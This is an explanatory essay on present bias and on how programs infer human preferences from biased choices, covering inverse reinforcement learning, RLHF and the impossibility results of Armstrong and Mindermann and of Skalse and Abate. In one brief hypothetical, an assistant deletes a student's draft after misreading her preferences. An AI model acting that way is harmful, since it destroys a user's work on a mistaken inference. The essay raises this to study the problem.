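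The contracts made people exercise more, whether or not they had wanted one. When the researchers assigned members a contract for at least 12 visits, those who had wanted it made about 3.5 extra visits, and those who had not made about 4. Since people sign these contracts for so many reasons, signing one is weak evidence of present bias.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Strack and Taubinsky suggest asking people how much money each option is worth to them. Suppose that a week in advance, someone would pay $1 to have the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is an 80% chance that she would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack and a 20% chance that she would pay $5 for the healthy one. On average, she would then pay only 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20 for the healthy snack.

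New information can't explain this fall if she correctly understood the possibilities in advance. She might value the healthy snack at more than $1 on some days and less on others, but the average should still be $1. A lower average suggests the unhealthy snack became more attractive because it was immediate. The test works only if she pays on the same later date in both cases and a dollar is worth as much to her when hungry as when full.

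Money values are also a better way to measure whether people know about their present bias. Someone who misjudges a contract may sign it when she shouldn't, which makes her seem to want commitment. If she states a value instead, it may be too high or too low, but such errors tend to cancel out across a large group. When Carrera and colleagues made members more aware of their habits, they became willing to pay more for incentives to exercise, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that some people expect to exercise less than they now want to. But about a third of the individual values were negative, as if those people would pay to exercise less, so the method is much more reliable for groups than for individuals.

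The explanations make different predictions:

| Why she reverses | If she gets better information in advance | Average money value of the healthy option as the moment comes near | Commitment contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias, and she doesn't know it | She probably still reverses | It falls | She sees no need for one |
| Present bias, and she knows it | She probably still reverses | It falls | She wants one if it will work |
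| Poor foresight | She chooses more patiently | It can fall for one kind of choice, but not on average over many kinds | She sees no need for one |
| New information | Her advance choice is more like her later one | It stays the same | She prefers to keep her options open |

A researcher could use these tests to find out why the smoker abandons her plan. On several Sundays, he could ask how much of next month's pay she would give up to avoid smoking the next day, and ask again on Monday mornings. If her average answer is lower on Mondays, occasional stressful mornings are not enough to explain why she smokes, provided she knew on Sunday how likely they were. He could then help her imagine the long-term effects of smoking in more detail. If she still values a day without cigarettes less on Mondays, her want for a cigarette probably grows as the time to smoke it comes near. She may not realise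 this on Sunday, and so turn down a commitment contract that could have helped her quit.

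## Learning preferences from the choices of a biased agent

A researcher who can question the smoker on Sundays and again on Mondays can test why she abandons her plan. A shopping website usually has only a record of what she bought. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The inverse method runs the other way:

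1. List the reward functions the person might have.
2. Choose a model of how someone with a given reward function would behave.
3. For each reward function on the list, calculate how probable the observed behaviour would be.
4. Favour the reward functions that make it most probable, allowing for how plausible each one was beforehand.

The usual model in the second step is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but sometimes slip:

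> probability of an action = *e*^(*α* × its value) ÷ the sum of *e*^(*α* × value) over all the available actions

The number *α* sets how reliable the person is. If it is 0, she chooses at random, and the larger it is, the more nearly she always takes the best action. With only two actions, the formula depends on the difference between their values:

> probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*α* × (value of A − value of B)))

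Researchers still rely on this model. For example, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses it to simulate the people who teach a robot.

### How a repeated lapse becomes a preference

Suppose the smoker buys a pack on 27 mornings out of 30, and *α* is 1. The formula gives a 90% chance of buying if a pack is worth about 2.2 points more to her than going without, so 2.2 is the best estimate. The formula allows for mistakes, but it counts the three mornings she didn't buy a pack as the mistakes. Another year of similar purchases would only make the estimate more certain. If she regrets nearly every pack, a program using this formula could predict her purchases very well and still be wrong about what she values.

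Random errors tend to cancel out over many choices, but a bias keeps causing errors in the same direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated the work, as people often do. A program that assumed noisy rationality couldn't distinguish this from a case in which she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

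Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. If the program attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting, it might infer that she enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that inference might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

### The restaurant grid

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents an early method for inferring preferences and biases together. In the paper, simulated agents walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store, one beside the shortest route to the café.

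Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café, but stops and eats at a donut store beside the route. If she had wanted a donut all along, she could have gone to the store's other branch, which was closer to where she started. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut store where Alice ate, and eats at the café. Alice behaves like a naive agent and Beth like a sophisticated one.

Evans and colleagues give each restaurant an immediate value and a delayed one. Suppose a donut is worth 10 points at once and −10 one step later, while a meal at the café is worth 6 at once and 6 one step later. Both women discount hyperbolically with *k* = 1. The shorter route to the café takes five steps and passes a donut store after three. The longer route takes seven steps. The other donut store is two steps from the start.

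| Option | Value at the start | Value outside the donut store on the route |
|---|---|---|
| Donut store on the route | 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.5 | 10 − 10/2 = 5 |
| Café by the shortest route | 6/6 + 6/7 = 1.86 | 6/3 + 6/4 = 3.5 |
| Other donut store | 10/3 − 10/4 = 0.83 | |
| Café by the longer route | 6/8 + 6/9 = 1.42 | |

At the start, Alice prefers the café and takes the shortest route, but when she passes the donut store on the way, she prefers a donut. Beth foresees that her own preference would change in the same way. She expects the shortest route to end with a donut worth 0.5, so her best option is the longer route to the café.

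An observer who sees only the walks has to work backwards to these values. Evans and colleagues' program considers many possible agents, each with its own values for the restaurants, beliefs about which are open, level of noise and rate of discounting. Each agent is also naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. Every combination within set limits starts out equally likely, and the program then applies Bayes' rule:

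> probability of an agent, given the walk ∝ probability of the walk, given the agent × prior probability of the agent

If Alice knows the area, the two main explanations left for her walk are that she chooses very erratically or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a donut, or she would not have headed for it, but not so much more that she could resist the donut.

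Beth's walk is harder to interpret if the noodle shop on her route is closed and she may not know it. She might have been avoiding donuts, or she might have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. The program therefore links what she might want to what she might have believed. Her walk suggests that she likes noodles if she was sure the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

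In another case, the program is given three trips by one agent. She eats at the donut store twice and at the café once, yet the program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. On her trip to the café she took Beth's longer route, which she would have had no reason to do if she simply preferred donuts. If she prefers the café, she may still have given in to a donut on the other trips. The probability rises further if the program starts by assuming that very erratic behaviour is unlikely. A program that ignored discounting would infer that she prefers donuts and treat the café trip as a random slip.

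A probability of 0.59 is not much better than even, which is reasonable after three trips. The result also depends on Evans and colleagues' choice to define her preference as her ranking before discounting. The program is therefore designed to infer what she wants when she plans the walk, rather than what she wants when she smells the donuts.

### What human judges inferred

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew the area and saw two earlier trips on which she had gone to the café. One group then saw Alice's walk and another saw Beth's, and both groups rated four explanations from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. People found it less plausible that the agent had wanted variety or a long walk.

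In the second experiment, people saw no earlier trips, and the agent might have had false beliefs. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in writing, and 40 explained Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, some thought the agent didn't know about the closer donut store. The program's three most probable explanations of each walk were the three that people gave most often. The program gave temptation less weight here because that explanation works only if the values of the café and the donut fall within a narrow range.

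In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% inferred that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but their margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly divided. Still, if people judged preferences by counting choices, most would have said the agent preferred donuts.

These experiments show that the program's inferences about strangers roughly match people's, but not that either are correct. Alice and Beth are fictional, so nobody can check what they wanted. Nisbett and Wilson found that people explain behaviour with whatever cause seems plausible, and a program that matched human judges perfectly would make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgment.

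### Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases an agent might have, whereas Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. They assumed that an agent has a *planner*, a process, rational or not, that turns the agent's reward function into behaviour, and they trained a neural network to imitate it.

Observing an agent's behaviour isn't enough to separate what it wants from how it plans, because any reward function can explain any behaviour when paired with some planner. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. In one version of their method they also knew what the agent wanted in some of the tasks, and in another they assumed that it planned almost perfectly.

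They tested both versions on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, or over- or underconfident about where their steps would take them. Each type also had a noisy variant. The score was the reward someone could earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a share of the maximum possible.

| How the program modelled the agent | Average score |
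|---|---|
| It assumed perfect planning | 67% |
| It assumed noisy rationality | 80% |
| It learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| It learned the planner, starting from perfect planning | 85% or 86%, depending on the training method |
| It learned the planner with neither kind of help | −4% or 3%, depending on the training method |

Learning the agent's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only when the program was given known rewards or started by assuming that the agent was competent. Without either, it learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted.

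The network also planned imperfectly. For agents who planned perfectly, an exact calculation scored 98%, compared with about 87% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact calculation even scored 96% or 97% for naive and sophisticated agents, although it relied on the false assumption that they planned well. Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, however odd her route. But when the naive and sophisticated agents also made random mistakes, the exact calculation scored only 48%, while the network scored more than 98%. These results come from small simulated tasks in 2019, so they are a poor guide to what current networks could learn.

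Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They assumed they knew what a driver wanted and inferred what she failed to notice. In their simplest simulation, a driver tries to reach a goal without hitting traffic cones or parked cars, and may skid on patches of ice. A driver who tends to overlook ice will drive over it even though she doesn't want to.

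They also tried to explain this driver's behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning, adding an imaginary reward for driving on ice and adjusting her noise and discounting to fit. Even the best fit was poor. The original simulated driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted one mostly crossed only one of them and sometimes failed to reach the goal. In this case, no adjustment they tried could explain the oversight as a preference.

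Banerjee and colleagues could recover such biases from about 12 minutes of simulated driving in traffic scenes taken from real roads. In the simpler grid, they found it harder to measure a tendency to overlook parked cars than a tendency to overlook cones, because the consequences of hitting a parked car are so bad that drivers mostly attend to it anyway. They have not yet tested the method on human drivers or tried to infer both what drivers want and what they overlook at the same time.

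### How wrong the model of a person can be

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts what we infer about people's preferences. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan inferred a biased agent's preferences using either a correct model of the agent or one that assumed noisy rationality. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further off. A program that assumes she sees both will infer that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to her as the larger one.

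If the program has an accurate model of a person's bias, biased behaviour can reveal more than perfect planning would. For example, if Beth walked straight to the café, that would show only that she prefers it to a donut. Her detour also shows that she expects the donut to tempt her.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in a model of how a person chooses can produce an enormous error in the rewards inferred from their choices. They measured the model's error by how far its predicted probabilities of actions differ from the person's real ones. When actions can vary continuously, as in steering a car, this error can be arbitrarily small and the inferred rewards can still be badly wrong. However, the proof uses an artificial person whose behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions the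 observer sees, and real people are unlikely to behave this way.

The encouraging result is an upper limit on the error:

> expected squared error in the inferred rewards ≤ (2/*c*) × average error in the model

Here *c* is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between possible reward functions. If the limit holds, halving the model's error halves the largest average error it could cause.

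The limit requires, roughly, that an action which becomes less attractive as some reward grows doesn't become attractive again as the reward grows further. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better won't make her choose vanilla. But Hong and colleagues admit that there are simple exceptions, and a sophisticated agent like Beth can be one. Suppose that the only donut store is on the shortest route, and that the immediate pleasure of a donut varies while everything else in the earlier example stays the same. If the pleasure is below 8.5 points, Beth can safely take the shortest route to the café. Between 8.5 and about 13.7, she takes the longer route. Above that, she takes the shortest route again, this time to get a donut.

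In Hong and colleagues' simulations, small errors in the model never led to large errors about rewards. Some of the simulated agents were short-sighted, but they discounted exponentially, so they did not reverse their preferences as Alice does. The researchers also had ten people play a game in which they steered a spacecraft to a landing pad, and a program had to infer where the pad was. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed they were skilled pilots would put the pad in the wrong place. The program's estimate steadily improved as the researchers made its model of the players more realistic. This is encouraging, but the program had to infer only one number, and the players all wanted the same thing.

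### Separating goals from beliefs

An observer who only watches people act may have trouble telling a strange goal from a false belief. Another way to learn a person's preferences is to show her two short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which she prefers. Many programs that learn from such comparisons assume that she adds up the rewards within each clip and tends to choose the clip with the larger total.

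Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that people comparing two clips of behaviour also consider what will happen next. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly, and each step costs 1 point. In one clip, the robot takes one step away from the treasure, towards the left edge of a grid. In the other, it takes two steps towards the treasure. The clips total −1 and −2 points, so a program that only added up rewards would predict that she would choose the first. Most people would choose the second, because it leaves the robot closer to the treasure. But someone who believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, would sensibly choose the first.

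Marklund and Van Roy therefore give each clip this score:

> score = rewards within the clip + *V*(the situation in which it ends)

*V* is the person's estimate of the rewards still to come, and it may be wrong. If two clips end in the same situation, *V* cancels out, so her choice depends only on the rewards within them. Comparisons between clips with different endings then reveal *V*. In the treasure example, a program using this score can attribute her choice to a belief about the left edge, whereas a program that assumed her beliefs were correct would infer that she wanted the robot to be there.

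They prove that this method can recover a person's goals even if her beliefs are false, given two assumptions. A reward function must be able to represent her preferences between complete futures. She must also judge each clip by the future she expects to follow it, using one consistent picture of how events unfold.

Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid, but only one of them believed that it could pass through walls. They made different choices between clips of the robot, yet the program inferred the same goal for both. It needed about 15,000 choices to do this accurately in a grid of only 25 squares, though it learned faster when both clips ended in the same place. The method can still fail if people judge clips differently than the method assumes. For instance, if someone with false beliefs scores each step by how far it falls short of what she thinks is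 the best move, the program may mistake her beliefs for goals.

Even small mistakes of this kind can be serious. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which slightly confusing what a person wants for its own sake with what she wants as a means leads to very poor results by her own standards. In chess, a player often prefers positions in which she has captured the opponent's queen because she wants to win. A program that came to value the capture itself might chase queens and lose games.

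### Discounting biased judgments

Developers of language models use comparisons like these in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People choose between pairs of answers, a program learns a reward function from their choices, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The developers usually assume noisy rationality with the same *α* for every choice, so the program treats a careful judgment and a predictable mistake as equally reliable.

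*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) varies *α* from one judgment to the next. Another language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. If a bias seems likely, the method lowers *α* towards 0, where the formula treats the choice as almost random and the program learns almost nothing from it.

They tested this on questions covering 29 kinds of bias, with simulated people who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Before training on these choices, a language model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. Training with a fixed *α* lowered this to about 1.7%, while training with a varying *α* raised it to 67.6%.

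The improvement depended on how well the other language model recognised each bias. Where it was right more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with training on a fixed *α*. Where it was right less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most one point. The method also discards biased choices without correcting them, so it would have no good judgments to learn from if everyone made the same mistake.

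Horter and colleagues' questions also have correct answers. One describes a politically active woman called Linda, and people tend to say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But no rule of probability makes it a mistake to buy cigarettes on Monday morning. Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule people's choices risks paternalism, and defend it only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally.

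## Why choices alone cannot settle what someone wants

A program that treats the smoker's Monday purchase as a lapse will infer different wants from a program that treats it as a sensible choice. If both predict her purchases equally well, watching her buy more cigarettes won't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observers can't solve this problem, however much behaviour they see, unless they add assumptions that they can't get from the behaviour.

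Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, paired with a planner, which contains all her good sense and biases. They suppose that an observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so he can learn nothing more by watching her. He still has to work out which planner and reward function produced her behaviour. Her behaviour alone can't settle this, because different pairs can produce the same behaviour, just as 3 and 4 multiply to 12 and so do 2 and 6.

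Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer can't rule out any reward function from a person's choices alone. The proof is short, because any reward function can be paired with a planner (a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour) that produces the same choices whatever the reward function is.

Some uncertainty about a person's rewards is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, would not change how she ranks her options. An observer can resolve other uncertainty by watching a competent person choose in more settings. If she drinks tea where there is no coffee, she may still prefer coffee, and the observer can find out when both are available. But if he doesn't know how competent she is, the uncertainty can remain however many settings he sees her in.

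### One slice of cake

Suppose a woman takes the cake whenever someone offers it. Three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for taking the cake | Reward for leaving it | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the cake and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Pick the action with the highest reward |
| She wants to avoid the cake and chooses as badly as possible | −1 | 0 | Pick the action with the lowest reward |
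| She wants nothing and acts by rote | 0 | 0 | Take the cake, whatever the rewards |

Most people would reject the second explanation immediately. Its planner is absurd, but the want it attributes to her is ordinary. Suppose a slice gives her 2 points of pleasure now and 3 points of harm later, and she gives the future half its proper weight. When the plate arrives, taking the cake is worth 2 − 3/2 = 0.5 to her, so she takes it, although it leaves her a point worse off. The cake's value is −1 in this account, as it is in the second explanation, and many dieters would recognise themselves in it.

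Her survival doesn't rule out that she always chooses as badly as possible, unless we assume that she wants to survive. If the second explanation covers everything she does, she wants to be hit by a bus and makes a mistake each time she steps out of its way. If the third covers everything, she steps aside by rote.

A robot that didn't know a person's reward function would have no safe way to serve her. Suppose it must decide whether to bring her cake. She may value cake at −1 and going without at 1, or the reverse, so either choice could leave her 2 points worse off than the other. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1 point. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved in 2017 that whatever a robot does, some reward function makes its expected loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

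### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They show that the absurd explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be:

1. Running a planner on its reward function reproduces the person's behaviour. A program for a pair that fits therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
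2. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into any of the three explanations. To get the first, for example, give 1 point to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, then pick the action with the most points.
3. Each of the three is therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits.

They also show that any sensible account of a person has an opposite of about the same length. Suppose the sensible account is that the woman wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation. The opposite account reverses the sign of every reward, so that she wants to ruin her health, but it also gives her a planner that reverses the signs back before doing what the sensible planner would do. The two reversals cancel out, so both accounts predict the same behaviour.

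These proofs depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible account and every other account takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results only for "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can do things like reverse a sign or pick the largest number from a list. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but researchers have not agreed on a definition of a reasonable language.

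Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is much longer than the shortest one. They give three arguments. First, a sensible account has to specify how large a mistake each action is. For the students with high social security numbers who offered more for a keyboard, it would have to specify how much of each offer was due to bias. The three explanations of the cake don't need this information, because in them the woman makes either no mistakes or the worst possible mistake every time. Second, people disagree about what is rational, so a sensible account also has to specify whose judgment it follows. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating wants from mistakes without finding one.

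None of these arguments is decisive. The first shows that a sensible account is long, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by calculating something like wants and biases. The second has a similar weakness, because any program that generates behaviour contains information that the behaviour doesn't, about how the behaviour is produced. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the third is not a proof.

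If the conjecture is false, simplicity could still favour the sensible account. A common rule halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit of program. If the sensible account were the shortest, and the three explanations of the cake were each 100 bits longer, the sensible account would start out 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as any of them. Nothing Armstrong and Mindermann prove about the three rules this out. Simplicity is less help against the opposite account, which may differ in length by only a few symbols. That difference depends on how the programming language writes a minus sign, which is not evidence of whether she wants to be healthy.

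Physicists trust simple theories, although they could also explain the whole history of the universe by an empty beginning and a "law" that lists everything that happened next. Their argument does not threaten that trust, because a physicist mainly wants correct predictions, including for experiments that nobody has run, and theories that agree on all of these are equally useful for that purpose. But a robot serving the cake eater needs to know her reward function. It might bring her cake if it accepted the first explanation and throw her cake away if it accepted the second, although both predict her behaviour perfectly.

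Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the third explanation, because acting by rote takes no extra time. Requiring only the reward function to be simple also favours the third explanation, while requiring only the planner to be simple favours the other two. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, introducing a blog post by Armstrong on the result, warns that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thinks it suggests, but doesn't prove, that the complexity penalties engineers use in machine learning would also fail.

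### When the observer knows how she discounts

In practice, researchers assume a particular kind of planner. If they assume the right one, a bias can help them infer what the agent wants, as Beth's detour did. In simulations for *Human irrationality*, every kind of bias except one helped at some strength. But Skalse and Abate prove that serious uncertainty about what the agent wants can remain even when an observer knows the agent's planner and discount function and has unlimited data.

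Suppose the cake eater can stay at home, which is worth 0, or walk to a café. At the café she must have either cake or coffee, which comes one step later. She discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1, so she gives that step half weight. The observer knows this and is considering two reward functions:

| | Walk | Cake | Coffee | Value of going, as she discounts | Value of going, if the next step has weight 0.9 |
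|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes the walk and enjoys the cake | −2 | 6 | 4 | −2 + 6/2 = 1 | −2 + 5.4 = 3.4 |
| She enjoys the walk and dislikes the cake | 3 | −4 | −6 | 3 − 4/2 = 1 | 3 − 3.6 = −0.6 |

Under both reward functions, going is worth 1 point more to her than staying, and cake is worth 2 points more than coffee. If she chooses noisily with *α* = 1, she will go to the café about 73% of the time and choose cake there about 88% of the time under either function, so the observer could not find out which one is hers, however long they watched.

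This uncertainty wouldn't matter to an assistant that also gave the next step half weight, because going to the café would be worth 1 point under either reward function. But it would matter if the assistant tried to correct her impatience by using exponential discounting with *γ* = 0.9, because the assistant should then take her to the café if the first reward function is hers and keep her at home if the second is.

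Skalse and Abate's theorem covers far more than this example. For any reward function a person might have, there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best plan under the assistant's exponential discounting. The conditions are:

- There are finitely many situations and actions, and every sequence of choices ends within a fixed number of steps.
- She chooses noisily, and she is naive, sophisticated or resolute.
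- The assistant gives a reward one step away a different weight than she does.
- Her actions affect her chance of reaching at least one situation before the end.
- She could have any reward function.

They also prove a weaker result for an assistant that matches her weight for the next step but not for some later one. In that case, the problem arises in some environments, but not necessarily all. No exponential function matches a hyperbolic one at every delay, so an assistant that replaces hyperbolic discounting with exponential discounting can't rule the problem out. The first theorem also applies to two exponential discounters if one is more patient than the other.

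These results are less sweeping than Armstrong and Mindermann's. They concern choices in one fixed environment, so the observer might settle the question by offering the woman cake at home, where she could refuse it. This would help only if she valued cake equally in both places. Earlier research cited by Skalse and Abate reduced uncertainty about rewards by combining several environments, but it assumed exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate also prove only that a rival reward function exists, not that a program would choose it. A program that assumed from the start that people rarely walk to a café for cake they dislike would favour the first reward function. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't come from her choices.

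### Agreement about other people's mistakes

People seem to infer what others want without using any of these theorems. Most people who saw Alice stop at the donut store on her way to the café explained it in similar ways, and nobody would explain the woman's choice about the cake by saying that she always chooses as badly as possible. If observers agree this widely, the problem may be only theoretical.

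Armstrong and Mindermann answer that their result applies to human observers too. People can't have learned from behaviour alone how to separate wants from mistakes, so if they agree about what someone wants, they must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they set a standard for judging behaviour and nobody can deduce them from observation.

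People share assumptions about which influences on a choice are biases. Psychologists can find out what these assumptions are by asking, but the answers don't show whether the assumptions are correct. For example, nearly everyone would call it a mistake to pay more for a keyboard because of one's social security number, but not to pay more for chocolate because it tastes better. Both the number and the taste can raise the price someone offers, and the prices alone don't show which one is a bias. A program that copied the popular view would adopt a standard for what should influence people.

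An observer can guess what other people want from what he would want himself, because their brains are similar to his. This similarity could justify treating the assumptions as ordinary facts only if he knew his own wants and could tell which of his own actions were mistakes. Earlier evidence suggests that he will often be wrong about what influenced him.

People also agree less than the easy cases suggest. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. One reader of Armstrong's blog post objects that people can predict one another's values in most cases, and that society depends on this. Another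 replies that such predictions work only because people mostly deal with others like themselves. Even successful predictions don't show that an observer has identified what someone wants, since assuming that the cake eater acts by rote would predict her behaviour equally well.

### What she says and what she concludes

Even if the cake eater said she wished she ate less cake, that would not settle what she wants. Speaking is part of her behavior, and Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows everything she would ever do or say. If she acts by rote, that includes her speech. As with any stated preference, her words are evidence only if she knows what she wants and is willing to say so.

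Part of that assumption is factual. Researchers can test whether people's reports predict their choices, as Morris and colleagues did for people choosing between homes, and the answer varies with the kind of report. But this test uses choices as the standard, so it can't show which to trust when a person's words and choices conflict. If the woman says she doesn't want cake and then takes it every time, her past choices predict her next one better than her words do. An observer who still gives her words more weight has judged that they reflect what she wants better than her choices do.

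*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the difficulty of identifying rewards from demonstrations as a reason to ask people for feedback instead. Feedback gives a program new evidence, but the program still has to assume some rule that connects people's answers to their rewards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, and test whether researchers can get people to express preferences in a way that fits the rule more closely. If people learn to answer by the rule, it will describe their answers accurately. But the researchers still chose the rule, and answers that fit it better may not reflect what people wanted before they learned it.

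Reflection likewise involves both a fact and a judgment. An observer could find out what the woman would conclude about cake after a quiet hour of thought by giving her the hour. Deciding that this conclusion is what she wants, and that her behaviour at the table is the mistake, is a judgment. The observer must also choose which hour to use, because people's opinions of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Armstrong later proposed building up a person's values from many small comparisons, each tied to the mental model the person was using when making it. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes the method as then sorting these comparisons into levels and combining them from the top down. The comparisons might be facts about the person, but someone has to choose the procedure for combining them.

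### Looking inside the head

Knowledge of the brain would add information that behaviour does not provide. The blog post *Learning human preferences* uses "black-box" to mean knowledge of how an agent would respond to every input, and contrasts this with access to the agent's internal workings. All of the proofs about the cake eater assume black-box knowledge.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside a person's reasoning helps to show what she wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win his money, and call because the odds favor her. Or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing, and call because his confidence suggests that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact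 opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

If Alice were a computer program, a reader could find the difference in her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Which calculation she performs is a fact, but to identify it the reader has to know that the number labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. A brain has no such labels, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what each signal represents, partly from the behaviour it accompanies.

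In another example, from Armstrong's blog post, even the complete program isn't enough. An agent keeps pressing one button. If an outsider flips a switch, the agent presses a second button instead, and if he flips it again, the agent returns to the first. That is all there is to know about the agent, but at least three reward functions fit:

- It wants to press the first button, and the switch forces it to do something else, like coercive brain surgery.
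- It wants to press the second button, and the switch frees it from a constraint.
- It always does what it wants, and the switch changes what that is.

Manipulative advertising raises the same question about people. If a woman starts buying cake after seeing an advertisement, she may have learned of something she already wanted, or the advertisement may have given her a new want or bypassed her judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann say that someone overrides a person's reward function by putting her in a situation where her behaviour scores badly on it. This definition is useful, but an observer can apply it only after deciding what her reward function is.

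A reader of Armstrong's post suggests settling the button case by asking whether the switch harms the agent's evolutionary fitness. That question has a factual answer, but using fitness to measure what an agent wants is another assumption, and a poor one for people who use contraception. Similarly, the brain experiments that separated wanting from liking in rats don't show which of the two belongs in the reward function and which is part of a faulty planner.

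### How much one has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions about planners and rewards would let a program learn the rest from data. One of Armstrong's readers thinks this should be fairly easy. He gives the example of picking up a knife one morning and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. If we assume that this wasn't a mistake, he argues, we can reject any reward function under which he wanted to be stabbed, and a set of similar examples would eliminate most of the harmful reward functions.

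Armstrong replies that excluding one bad explanation is easy, but a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thinks that anyone who adds enough examples to exclude them all will have written out the person's values by hand. The reader doubts this, because each example rules out a large class of reward functions at once. Neither of them tested his view on real people. Shah and colleagues' simulations give the reader some support, since their program did well once it started by assuming that agents planned well. But the researchers could check its answers because they had placed the rewards themselves, whereas nobody has a separate record of what the cake eater wants.

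## Which of a person's conflicting wants should count

The cake eater takes a slice whenever someone offers it, says she wishes she ate less, and might reach a third view after an hour's thought. A baker deciding how many cakes to make only has to predict what she will buy, but a friend wondering whether to hide the plate has to decide which of the cake eater's wants should count. The friend can't decide this from her behaviour alone and needs some other reason to put one want ahead of the others.

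### Taking choices as the real preference

In a post on Econlib (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that much talk about weak self-control, perhaps most of it, is simply what people are supposed to say. He imagines a drunk who has lost his wife and children and sincerely prefers alcohol to them. If the man admits this, people will be horrified. If he says he was a fool, he gets some pity, and he can keep drinking either way. Caplan's argument runs roughly as follows:

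1. People judge a wrongdoer less harshly if he says he wants to change.
2. So he has a reason to say it whether or not it is true.
3. If he really wanted to change, he would buy help in changing when someone offered it.
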